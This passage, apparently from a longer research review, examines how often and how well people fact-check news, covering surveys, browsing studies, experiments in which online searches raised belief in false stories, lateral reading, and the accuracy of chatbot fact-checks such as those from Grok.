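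Not everyone who makes a request wants to know the answer. *Fact-check?* (2026), which counts slightly fewer requests (1.56 million), notes that some users tag the AI to mock the person who posted. A public request can embarrass an opponent before the AI answers, but in Bodishtianu's experiment nobody else could see who pressed the button.

The answers were less reliable too. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, which means many of these posts were hard to judge.

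### "Not important enough"

People often skip checking a claim because they don't care whether it is true. In *Iranian scientists and French showers*, Gottlieb, Baker and Détienne (2023) asked 16 French and English adults which of six tweets they would check, and why. The researchers chose tweets that were neither obviously true nor obviously false. Participants declined to check slightly more than half the time. They said that a tweet was not important enough in 30% of cases, obviously false in 20%, and obviously true in 10%.

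The answers are consistent with Bodishtianu's finding that people check more when a claim matters to society, but the sample is tiny and most of the tweets were trivial. One claimed that only 43% of French people shower daily, and another that Britain makes more varieties of cheese than France. A fabricated confession by a Senate candidate would seem more important to most people.

The participants later worked in pairs to check two tweets, and their conversations reveal a motive that a survey could easily miss. Two English women had rated the tweet about French showers as totally credible but still chose to check it. They joked about the "stinky French" as they began, and Gottlieb and colleagues suspect they wanted to confirm what they already believed. This resembles the checking for affirmation that Walter and colleagues describe.

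Requests on X also suggest that attention plays a role. Since 2024, users have been able to press a button to ask volunteers to add a correction, called a Community Note, to a post. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 5.9 million requests from 1.7 million users in about ten months, an average of 3.5 per user. Just over half of the requests were for 6.3% of the posts that received any.

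*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) found that these requests concerned highly visible posts. The average request was for a post with 4.8 million views, while the average note that contributors wrote was on a post with 2.2 million. If every viewer were equally likely to press the button, a post with twice as many viewers would get twice as many requests, so these figures don't show that each viewer of a popular post was more likely to ask for a correction.

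### Checking less in company

Each viewer of a popular post may be less likely to check it. In 2017, Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar of Columbia University published eight experiments on whether people check less when they feel others are present. HealthDay reports that each had between 175 and 385 participants. In one, people marked 36 headlines as true or false, or flagged them for checking. Half the participants saw only their own username at the side of the screen, and the other half saw the names of 102 other people who were supposedly logged on.

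According to Columbia Business School, people flagged 35% fewer statements on average when they thought others were present. The researchers found more support for the explanation that being in a crowd makes people feel safe and therefore less vigilant than for two others, that people leave the work to others or think it rude to question what others accept. When people in the group setting first did an exercise to make them more vigilant, they flagged nearly twice as many statements.

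As with Bodishtianu's bonus, incentives did not change the pattern. Information Today's *Fact checking and group think* describes versions of the experiment in which people gained or lost points for flagging. Party did not affect how often people flagged statements for verification either, although Democrats and Republicans each rated their own side's candidates as more truthful.

Flagging is an imperfect measure of checking, because it was also the only way to avoid answering true or false. Some people who saw other usernames may have felt more confident and so had less reason to avoid answering. Still, the result suggests that a long list of likes and comments under a fake could discourage viewers from checking it, even as the total number of correction requests rises.

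The University of Oxford (2025) describes research by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues in which people were more likely to engage with a correction if they had even a slight connection to the person who posted it, such as a follow or a like. Being in the same political party did not by itself increase engagement.

### Does a deepfake put people off checking?

A realistic video might discourage checking because it seems conclusive. Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, tested this in May 2021 with a false claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. On a simulated Facebook page, 105 Americans read the claim as text, and 103 saw a deepfake of an invented World Health Organization doctor explaining it. Participants then rated how willing they were to verify or debunk the claim, from 1 to 7.

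The average was 4.68 for both versions, although the deepfake produced stronger false beliefs. But the results varied with how relevant people considered cancer prevention to themselves.

| Personal relevance of cancer prevention | Willingness to check the text | Willingness to check the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.96 | 4.62 |
| High | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Lee and Hameleers conclude that the deepfake discouraged checking among people who cared most about the issue. These people were half a point less willing to check the deepfake than the text, but still slightly more willing than people who cared little. The deepfake also seems to have made the less concerned group more willing to check. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and with about 100 people per version, the half-point drop on its own could easily be chance.

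It is also easy to say that one would check, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did. Participants in Bodishtianu's experiment could find out the truth with one click, but they left more than a fifth of their button presses unused.

People who said they cared about accuracy were no less persuaded by the deepfake. Lee and Hameleers asked participants whether they tried to reach accurate conclusions about health, for example by always verifying information with different sources. Those who scored high believed the cold-water claim more after the deepfake than after the text (3.41 versus 2.51 on a seven-point scale). Among low scorers, belief was almost the same after the deepfake (2.80) as after the text (2.74).

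The high scorers may have overstated how careful they were. Or they may have wanted the right answer and taken the video as the better evidence, since a doctor explaining a risk on camera may seem more trustworthy than a paragraph attributed to her.

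## What people say they do to check the news

People in Bodishtianu's experiment checked about 40% of the news items they saw when they had a free "verify" button. In Pew Research Center's *What does it mean to 'do your own research'*, a December 2025 survey of 3,560 US adults, 82% said that they "do their own research" at least sometimes to find out whether a news story is accurate, and 37% said that they do so extremely or very often.

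### Little difference between the parties

Thirty-nine percent of Republicans and 37% of Democrats said they often do their own research, and 17% of each said they rarely or never do. Each group includes independents who lean toward that party. With perhaps 1,700 people in each group, the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Age and education mattered more. People aged 65 or older were less likely than younger people to say they do their own research at least sometimes, and people with no education beyond high school were less likely to say so than people with more education. A majority in both groups still said they do.

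People probably check the news somewhat less than they say they do. Ninety-four percent of Americans consider it at least somewhat important to check the news this way, so it is a little embarrassing to admit not doing it. If Republicans and Democrats feel this pressure equally, they could give the same answers even if one side checks more than the other.

People also trust their own checking skills much more than other people's. In Pew Research Center's *Who should make sure people know how to verify news*, which uses the same survey, 79% were at least somewhat confident that they would know how to check a story, but only 25% were that confident in other people. These answers are hard to reconcile unless people underestimate one another or many of the 79% are wrong about themselves.

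### What counts as research

Republicans and Democrats may give the same answer but mean different things by "research". Pew asked what people usually think of when they hear about someone "doing their own research". The table shows the percentage who included each activity, again grouping people who lean toward a party with that party.

| Activity | Conservative Republicans | Moderate or liberal Republicans | Conservative or moderate Democrats | Liberal Democrats |
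|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing different sources | 89 | 83 | 82 | 87 |
| Looking at scientific studies | 78 | 75 | 76 | 83 |
| Using a search engine | 72 | 76 | 74 | 72 |
| Questioning major news organizations | 78 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| Questioning official sources | 74 | 68 | 66 | 67 |
| Looking for firsthand experiences | 71 | 66 | 61 | 54 |
| Discussing it with friends or family | 44 | 42 | 38 | 30 |

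Conservative Republicans stand out on questioning news organizations, at 78%, while the other three groups are almost identical, so the divide is not between the parties. The widest gap is over firsthand experiences, which 71% of conservative Republicans and 54% of liberal Democrats count as research.

Comparing sources or using a search engine is a way of checking the news, but questioning a news organization isn't always. A voter might read in a newspaper that the "King James" sermon is synthetic and think that the newspaper would say that anyway. That voter has questioned a major news organization without learning anything about the video. Looking for firsthand accounts can also mislead people, because a realistic fake can pass for one.

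The table doesn't show what people themselves do. Someone may associate "doing your own research" with distrust of the media because other people use the phrase that way, especially in arguments about vaccines.

### People who don't know where to turn

In 2025, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asked people in many countries where they would go to check something important online that they suspected was false. *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that the most common answer, given by 38%, was a news source they trust. Official sources, such as government websites, and search engines came next. Thirteen percent didn't know what they would do.

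People on the political right were less likely than others to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia. But the difference was larger between people who placed themselves politically and people who didn't. Asked to place themselves between left and right, 20% of respondents answered "don't know", more than the 15% on the left or the 15% on the right. Of those who answered "don't know", 29% also didn't know how they would check a suspicious claim.

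The overall figure of 13% includes the people who could not place themselves politically, so comparing their 29% with it understates the difference. They contribute 0.20 × 29 = 5.8 of the 13 points, which leaves 7.2 points for the other 80% of respondents. About 9% of those other respondents therefore didn't know what they would do. People who could not place themselves were about three times as likely not to know, and they gave nearly half of all the "don't know" answers.

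Some of this may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Someone hurrying through a survey can tick "don't know" on both questions without being confused about either politics or the news. But unplaced respondents were almost as likely as others to name some informal sources, such as a person they trust or comments from other users, so they weren't all skipping the question.

People with little formal education were also much less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely to name only one source or none. Younger people named the established sources about as often as older people did, but were more likely to add social media, other users' comments and AI chatbots.

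Education doesn't seem to matter everywhere. HSE University's *HSE Researchers Determine Which Internet Users Are More Likely to Fact-Check* reports that in national surveys of Russians in 2022 and 2024, education had little or no effect on whether people tried to verify false information they had come across. Younger people, people with higher incomes and residents of Moscow and St. Petersburg were more likely to try.

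Surveys that compare only Republicans with Democrats can't show the divide between engaged and disengaged people, because they leave out people who lean toward neither party. Experiments on motivated reasoning, including Thaler's, often leave them out of the main analysis too. But they have little partisan reason to believe or reject a political fake, so a better fake or an easily found correction may influence them most.

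### Doubting a claim without checking it

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) asks internet users whether they have seen anything online that they doubted, whether they checked it and, if not, why not. Its *Information Integrity* reports that in 2025, 80% had doubted something, up from 63% in 2023, and 76% of those who had doubts checked. The Irish Examiner's *More of us doubting online information but many don't check its accuracy* presents the 24% who didn't check as a problem.

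Of that 24%, 86% said they already knew that the content or its source was unreliable, and 10% said they lacked the skills or knowledge to check. Out of every 100 Irish internet users, about 61 doubted something and checked it, and 19 doubted something and did not. Of these 19, 16 or 17 had already rejected the claim, and only about 2 said they didn't know how to check.

People who don't check a video aren't necessarily credulous, in the sense of accepting claims on too little evidence. They may skip the check because they are sure the video is fake.

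The 20% of people who reported no doubts at all are more likely to be credulous. Only 40% of women aged 75 or older had doubted anything they saw online, compared with 96% of men aged 30 to 44, but some of the older women may have come across less false material. Statistics Netherlands' *7 in 10 people sometimes doubt the truth of information seen online* reports a similar Dutch survey, in which 63% of people had doubted something on social media and only 25% had doubted something on a news website. A person who reads one newspaper's website and avoids social media could therefore have good reason to doubt little.

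People who say "I already knew" are also expressing confidence, which may be misplaced, as it often was among people who skipped the "verify" button. If a partisan in the Warren study had decided at a glance that genuine footage was fake, he could have sincerely told the CSO that he didn't check because he already knew. He would have been wrong because his acceptance threshold was too high, and a check could have corrected him.

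The Irish figure of 86% is unusually high. In the Netherlands, 65% of people who didn't check said they already knew the information was unreliable, while about 20% didn't know how to check. The 2021 figures for the whole European Union are almost the same as the Dutch ones. Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, reports that 52% of people had seen doubtful content and 26% had checked it, while 17% didn't check because they already knew it was unreliable and about 5% didn't because they lacked the skills. If all these percentages have the same base, 26% of people saw doubtful content and didn't check it. Of that group, 65% (17 of 26) already knew it was unreliable and 19% (5 of 26) lacked the skills.

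The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that 9.78% of people in Greece checked doubtful content in 2025, the lowest rate in the EU. The average was 29.16%, and the highest rate was Ireland's, at 63.64%. These percentages appear to be of everyone surveyed, not just people with doubts, because the Irish rate is close to the 61% obtained by multiplying the CSO's 80% by its 76%. Greece could therefore rank last because few Greeks doubt what they see, because few of those with doubts check, or both.

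The EU measure also counts as a checker anyone who checked something in the previous three months. Someone who doubted 50 posts and looked up one counts the same as someone who looked up all 50. A country can therefore have many checkers even if people there check only a small fraction of what they doubt.

### What people's browsers recorded

Web-tracking studies record what people read online, so they don't depend on people's accounts of their own habits. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) used data from 2,525 Americans who let the polling company YouGov record the pages they visited on desktop and laptop computers from October 7 to November 14, 2016. Of these participants, 25.3% visited at least one article from PolitiFact, Snopes, FactCheck.org or the Washington Post's Fact Checker.

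The researchers also recorded visits to 490 websites that often published false or dubious stories. The table divides all participants by whether they visited such a site and whether they read a fact-check.

| | Read a fact-check | Read none | Share of the row who read one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited an untrustworthy site | 18.6% | 25.7% | 42% |
| Did not visit one | 6.7% | 49.0% | 12% |

People who visited untrustworthy sites were more than three times as likely as others to read a fact-check. This may be because people who read a lot of news tend to come across both good and bad sources, rather than because dubious stories sent them looking for corrections. Guess and colleagues found that people who read more ordinary news also visited more untrustworthy sites.

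The fact-checks people read were seldom about the false stories they had seen. Of 111 people who read an article that a fact-checker had debunked, only three (2.7%) read the fact-check debunking it, though with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 8%. People also rarely turned to Google, which was among the next few pages they opened within 30 seconds after only 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites, compared with 4.0% of visits to ordinary news sites.

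This 2.0% and Ireland's 76% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that nearly everyone who claims to check is lying. The Irish question was about people who had doubts, whereas many visitors to a dubious website presumably believed what they read. The Irish figure also counts anyone who checked at all, while the Google figure counts individual visits. And the tracking software missed people who searched later, used a phone or asked a friend.

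Counting visits to fact-checking sites also misses most checking. In the Russian surveys, about a third of users said they looked for the original source, but only about 3% said they used a fact-checking service. Sometimes there is no fact-check to read. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) looked for fact-checks of 135 false or misleading stories from the 2022 US election and found them for only 63. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search covered only the first ten Google results and excluded sources rated as biased. A lack of fact-checks can't explain why only three of the 111 readers saw the relevant one, because fact-checkers had covered all of those articles, though some of the checks may have appeared too late.

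### Fact-checks mostly reach heavy news users

People who follow fact-checkers on social media tend to be heavy users. Ray, Bhalla and Taneja, in *Partisan news users in the United States and India* (2025), analyzed more than 7 million accounts on X, using data from 2020 and 2021. Among followers of the same partisan news outlet, those who also followed a fact-checker typically followed more accounts, posted more and liked more posts than those who didn't. This was true on the left and the right in both the United States and India.

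Ray and colleagues also report that following a partisan outlet made people less likely to follow a fact-checker, especially if the outlet leaned right. That result is much weaker because of how they chose the accounts. The American sample contained only people who followed at least one of six partisan outlets or two fact-checkers, PolitiFact and Snopes. Anyone in it who followed none of the partisan outlets must have followed a fact-checker, so partisans would look less interested in fact-checks even if they weren't.

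Among American users, followers of right-leaning outlets were less likely than others to repost fact-checks but more likely to reply to them. Replies often express disagreement, so some of these people probably read the fact-checks and rejected them. Tracking data would count them as readers of fact-checks, the same as people who changed their minds.

### Different outlets, different corrections

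Newer browsing data show a partisan difference that the Pew survey does not. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked about 1,500 Americans on phones and computers around each of the 2020 and 2022 elections. They recorded who read about the false claim that widespread fraud had decided the 2020 election.

| Saw at least one | Biden voters, 2020 | Trump voters, 2020 | Biden voters, 2022 | Trump voters, 2022 |
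|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fact-check about fraud | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Any article challenging the claim with evidence | 45% | 36% | 24% | 19% |

Very few people in either party read a formal fact-check. In 2020, 1% of participants accounted for 64% of all fact-check views. Ordinary news stories that explained why the fraud claims were false reached far more people. On average, Biden voters saw 14.3 articles that challenged the claims, and Trump voters saw 3.5.

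Both groups viewed about 650 to 670 news pages on average, so the difference in 2020 did not come from how much news they read. Lavigne and colleagues shuffled one part of people's reading at a time and measured how much the gap of 10.8 articles shrank. Shuffling which outlets people used for fraud stories removed 45% of the gap, and shuffling how much of their reading was about fraud removed 33%. Shuffling which fraud articles they saw within each outlet removed only 3%, so there was little sign that Trump voters visited the Washington Post's website but skipped the articles they wouldn't like.

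Lavigne and colleagues doubt that motivated reasoning sustains the fraud belief, because fact-checks worked when people saw them. In a January 2021 experiment, reading an Associated Press fact-check lowered belief in the false claims by 0.2 points on a four-point scale, with no measurable difference between the parties. But motivation could also affect which outlets people choose, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell deliberate avoidance from habit. The fraud claim also favored only one side, and Biden voters might have avoided corrections just as much if the false claim had favored them.

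The browsing records don't support the idea that older people are worse informed because they check less. Lavigne's percentages imply that about 40% of Trump voters aged 65 or older saw an article challenging the fraud claims in 2020, compared with about 15% of those under 35. Among Biden voters, the share was about 47% in both age groups. The sample included few young Trump voters, and the data exclude social media, where young people may have seen corrections. Older people were, however, more likely to visit untrustworthy sites. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) found that 37.4% of people aged 65 or older visited one before the election, compared with 26.2% of all adults.

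The choice of outlet also affects what people learn when they compare sources, which is what Americans of all political views most often mean by research. Around the 2020 election, 48% of New York Times articles that mentioned election fraud challenged the claims with evidence, compared with 11% at the conservative Western Journal. Someone who read three of these articles at either outlet could truthfully tell Pew that they had done their own research. If the articles were chosen at random, the Times reader would have a 14% chance of seeing no challenge backed by evidence, and the Western Journal reader would have a 71% chance.

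## Searching online to test a false story: does checking help?

People who doubt a story often search for it online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

### Testing stories while they were new

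Fake news experiments often use stories that fact-checkers have already debunked, so a search easily turns up the answer. Aslett and colleagues wanted stories as new as the ones people usually come across. Each day of the experiments, they took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear politics. In four of the five studies, American participants read the articles within three days of publication.

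Fact-checking organizations had covered few of these articles so far, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers from national media organizations and paid them $10 per article. The fact-checkers rated each article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine, and the researchers used the most common rating as the official answer. Participants chose from the same three options.

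Studies 1 and 5 randomly assigned some people to search before answering and compared them with people who were not told to search. In studies 2 to 4, the same people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Study | Comparison | Articles | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two groups | Up to 2 days old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
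| 2 | Before and after | Up to 2 days old | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Before and after | The same ones, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after | COVID-19, up to 3 days old | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Two groups | Up to 3 days old | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The 5.7-point rise in study 1 is a relative increase of 19%, which implies that belief in the false articles went from about 30% to 36%. The relative increases in studies 2 to 4 were between 18% and 22%. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to "false".

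### Readier to believe, or worse at judging?

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so it may mainly have lowered people's threshold for accepting an article as true. In study 1, belief in false articles rose by about 0.16 standard deviations on the bell curve. If people who didn't search accepted 60% of the true articles (an assumed figure), belief in those rose by about 0.19, and truth sensitivity stayed almost the same. In studies 2 to 4, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, which suggests that truth sensitivity fell slightly. But these studies had no group that answered twice without searching, so some people may have changed their minds just because they thought about the article again.

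Searching did help people recognize true stories from low-quality websites, raising belief in them by 8 to 23 points. Most people already believed true stories from mainstream sites, and belief in these rose clearly only in studies 1 and 5.

The evidence that searching fails to expose false stories is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The main measure grouped "could not determine" with "false or misleading", so it captured changes from unsure to "true" but not from unsure to "false". The researchers also asked for a rating from 1 to 7, which captures both. On that scale, belief in false articles rose by about a quarter of a point in studies 2 to 4, but the increases in studies 1 and 5, which had separate comparison groups, could be due to chance.

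Some of the "false" articles were also debatable. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The effect of searching was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. The category included misleading articles, which can present accurate facts without their context. A reader who looked up such an article could find those facts confirmed and reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that its central claim was true.

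### What the search engine returned

In study 5, people in the search group had to use Google and install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited and the first ten results of each search. The researchers then looked up each news site's score from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate sites from 0 to 100 for reliability. They counted any site below 60 as unreliable.

When people searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in the results, compared with 15% for true articles. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Mainstream outlets may not have covered a newly invented story, while low-quality sites copy it from one another. People who search using the story's distinctive wording then find those copies.

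One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that used the phrase "engineered famine," 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

Copies of a story can mislead a careful reader who mistakes them for independent reports. Suppose a reader thinks a story has a 30% chance of being true, and that each independent report should double the odds (these figures are invented). One report raises the probability to 46%, and five raise it to 93%. If all five reports are copies of the same article, the probability should rise only to 46%, or less if the original source is unreliable.

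About 9% of searches used the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap remained large (57% versus 18%) when the researchers excluded the original article from the results. But so few people copied the headline or address that these searches made up only about a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site (about 7 of the 26 in every 100 searches). Telling people not to paste headlines would therefore prevent only a minority of the bad results, unless they also stopped borrowing phrases like "engineered famine".

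When at least 10% of the links in their results were to unreliable sites, searchers believed false articles more than people who hadn't searched. When all the news sites scored above 85 for reliability, searchers believed the articles about as much as people who hadn't searched, so even good results didn't make them more skeptical. Perhaps the reliable sites covered the general topic without addressing the false claim. The comparison between the two groups of searchers is only suggestive, because people who saw mostly unreliable or mixed results may differ from those who saw reliable ones.

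A further weakness of study 5 is that 62% of people in the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, probably because the extension was awkward to use. Among those who stayed, the researchers found no significant demographic differences between the groups, but the searchers could still have differed in patience or interest.

### Who got the bad results

People with lower digital literacy were more likely to see unreliable sites, partly because they pasted headlines into the search engine more often. People one standard deviation higher in digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points less likely to paste a headline, a large difference given that only 9% of searches used the headline or web address.

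Political congeniality made less difference. People whose ideology matched the article's were slightly more likely to get unreliable results, by 3.7 points per standard deviation, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). The effect of unreliable results on belief also didn't clearly depend on whether the article was congenial. With only about 500 evaluations, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the data-void explanation doesn't require motivated reasoning, because someone who only wants the right answer can type the same words as a committed partisan and get the same misleading pages.

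### Why the "verify" button did better

When Bodishtianu's participants pressed the button, they got a reliable verdict from Snopes, so they were almost always right. Aslett's participants had to choose search terms, decide which results to trust and work out from them whether the article was true, often when no fact-check existed.

Aslett's experiment also included misleading stories that professionals disagreed about, while the button experiment did not. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. A correct answer helps people when they get one, but search engines often don't provide it.

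In study 3, people searched online to check the same articles months later, when reliable coverage should have been easier to find, but belief in the false ones still rose by 6.6 points. The researchers note that fact-checkers never examine most false stories.

### Checking the source instead of the claim

Researchers developed lateral reading by watching professional fact-checkers. A reader who lands on an unfamiliar page looks up its source on other websites before studying the page itself. Searching for the source could avoid a data void, because a site that published a new falsehood this morning may have a reputation going back years.

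Lateral reading differs from checklists that tell students to examine a page closely for signs of quality. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* gives the example of the CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A dishonest site can meet many of these criteria by looking professional, much as a good deepfake can pass a search for visual flaws.

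In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which means a typical trained person would do better than about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches they compared. But results varied so much that Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. That range implies a roughly 13% chance that a similar program would do harm.

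Much of the evidence comes from students. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* randomly assigned classrooms in an urban school district to lessons in lateral reading, and those students improved more at judging credibility. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) put similar lessons into an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards. These studies mainly tested whether students could assess a source, not whether they would reject a false story.

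Adults outside the classroom get less training. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up that recommended lateral reading on a simulated social media page, and found some evidence that using the technique made people more accurate. Participants could ignore the advice, so the pop-up's effect is only an indirect test of lateral reading.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a nationally representative German experiment with 2,666 adults that compared lateral reading with searching for the claim. Both produced small improvements in discernment, some of which could be due to chance. After two weeks, the trained groups were no longer clearly better than the control group. Lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while claim searching increased trust in trustworthy ones.

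Unlike Aslett and colleagues, the German researchers found no sign that searching for claims backfired. Their participants had learned a search strategy, whereas Aslett's had only brief instructions, which told them to use even a source they distrusted if they could find nothing better. But Aslett and colleagues found a similar backfire effect in an extra experiment with different instructions, and among people who had searched without being asked. The age of the stories may matter more, because even people with a good search strategy can't find reliable coverage if none has been written yet.

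### Asking a chatbot

Like the "verify" button, a chatbot gives a direct answer, but it usually has to find that answer itself. Early versions did this badly. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested fact-checks from a version of ChatGPT with no information from after 2021. When asked about a false headline about Hillary Clinton, it could reply only that she had been alive and well in 2021. Its fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

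Newer language models can search the web, but like people, they benefit much more from being given the answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved accuracy moderately, while giving the models relevant fact-checks improved it greatly. In its summary of the research, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center warns that the models could do worse on breaking news, because most of the claims predated the test.

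On X, people often ask Grok about posts that are only hours old. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after X introduced it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in many languages from spring 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something, and 37% were requests for other information. Roughly 77% of users asked Grok only once, and its replies typically reached few people besides the person who asked.

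*Fact-check?* covers 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Grok typically replied within a minute. When a post received a Community Note, the note typically appeared more than seven hours after the first request. Grok can therefore reach people long before other corrections do, but it has to answer when reliable information is scarcest.

Among posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. If those verdicts are broadly right, people on X question accurate posts about as often as false ones, and a good checking tool has to confirm about half the posts they ask about. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims, and only 8% of the verdicts in a collection of nearly 116,000 were "true".

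Grok's accuracy is hard to establish. *Fact-check?* cites a newer version of the earlier comparison with human fact-checkers, based on 188 posts instead of 100. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this standard, Grok was about as reliable as another fact-checker, though neither was very reliable on these posts.

The choice of chatbot can also affect the answer. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts that both assessed. For 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. Since Republicans more often ask Grok and Democrats more often ask Perplexity, they could sometimes get opposite answers about the same post, even if everyone believed what the chatbot told them.

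### Do partisans accept the answer?

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that side's principles. The 705 American participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a chatbot and then rated them again.

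In the first experiment, people used both chatbots. The table shows how the verdicts changed their trust.

| Headline | Chatbot called it true | Chatbot called it false |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False | +0.45 | −0.78 |

People mostly followed the chatbot regardless of its politics. The exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. A chatbot that the reader also saw as distant raised trust in these headlines less than one closer to the reader's own views. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

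People also followed the chatbot when it was wrong. Based on the table, a chatbot that always gave a verdict would have to be right about true headlines at least 51% of the time (0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96)) to avoid lowering trust in them on average. These chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, but they had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and many of the headlines came from such sites. On a new claim that no one had checked, they might be wrong much more often and still persuade people.

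When people could choose a chatbot in the second experiment, about 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People therefore seem more biased in choosing a source than in deciding whether to accept its answer, as they did when Peterson and Iyengar let partisans choose articles.

Partisan differences can return when people know which real chatbot wrote a fact-check. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the answer, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The chatbots in He's study had visible political leanings but no famous owner, which may be why people accepted them more evenly.

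Studies that compare a generic "AI" label with a human one have produced mixed results:

- The Institute for Public Relations summarizes an experiment with 645 people, who judged fact-checks less credible when these defended the other party. This bias was smaller when the label credited AI or a crowd of users than when it credited human experts, although people trusted the experts most overall.
- Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed Republicans posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump. AI labels reduced reactions, comments and reposts on false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers. The average effect of all the labels was small, at 1.8 points from a baseline of 57.5%.
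- University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Among 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, AI labels reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded to both about equally.

Hegemann measured engagement, and people can stop sharing a post without doubting it. The Colorado experiments also used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three larger experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still worked when readers knew AI had helped produce them. AI labels are therefore unlikely to put many people off, but it is less clear which party they help more.

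### Following the links

Chatbot users can catch some errors by opening the sources it cites. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 4% of people across 27 countries and territories say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

These percentages include people who never use the service for news. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so the 4% is roughly four in ten of them. The figure is low mainly because there are still few such users, and they may be quite willing to click. They were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess a source's reliability, which is close to having the chatbot do the lateral reading for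 them.

These are self-reports, and people may click less than they say. On X, Grok's answers often give them no link to click. In the *Fact-check?* data, only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 10% gave no evidence.

### When the search starts from a video

Nearly all this evidence is about written claims. Even on X, where videos are common, only 5% of the requests Grok answered in early 2026 were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 90% were about whether a stated claim was true.

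An experiment that began with video had a more encouraging result than Aslett's. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had doubted the videos from the start, and some might have lowered their ratings on reflection even if they hadn't searched. They were also checking what the speakers said about the virus, not whether the recordings were genuine.

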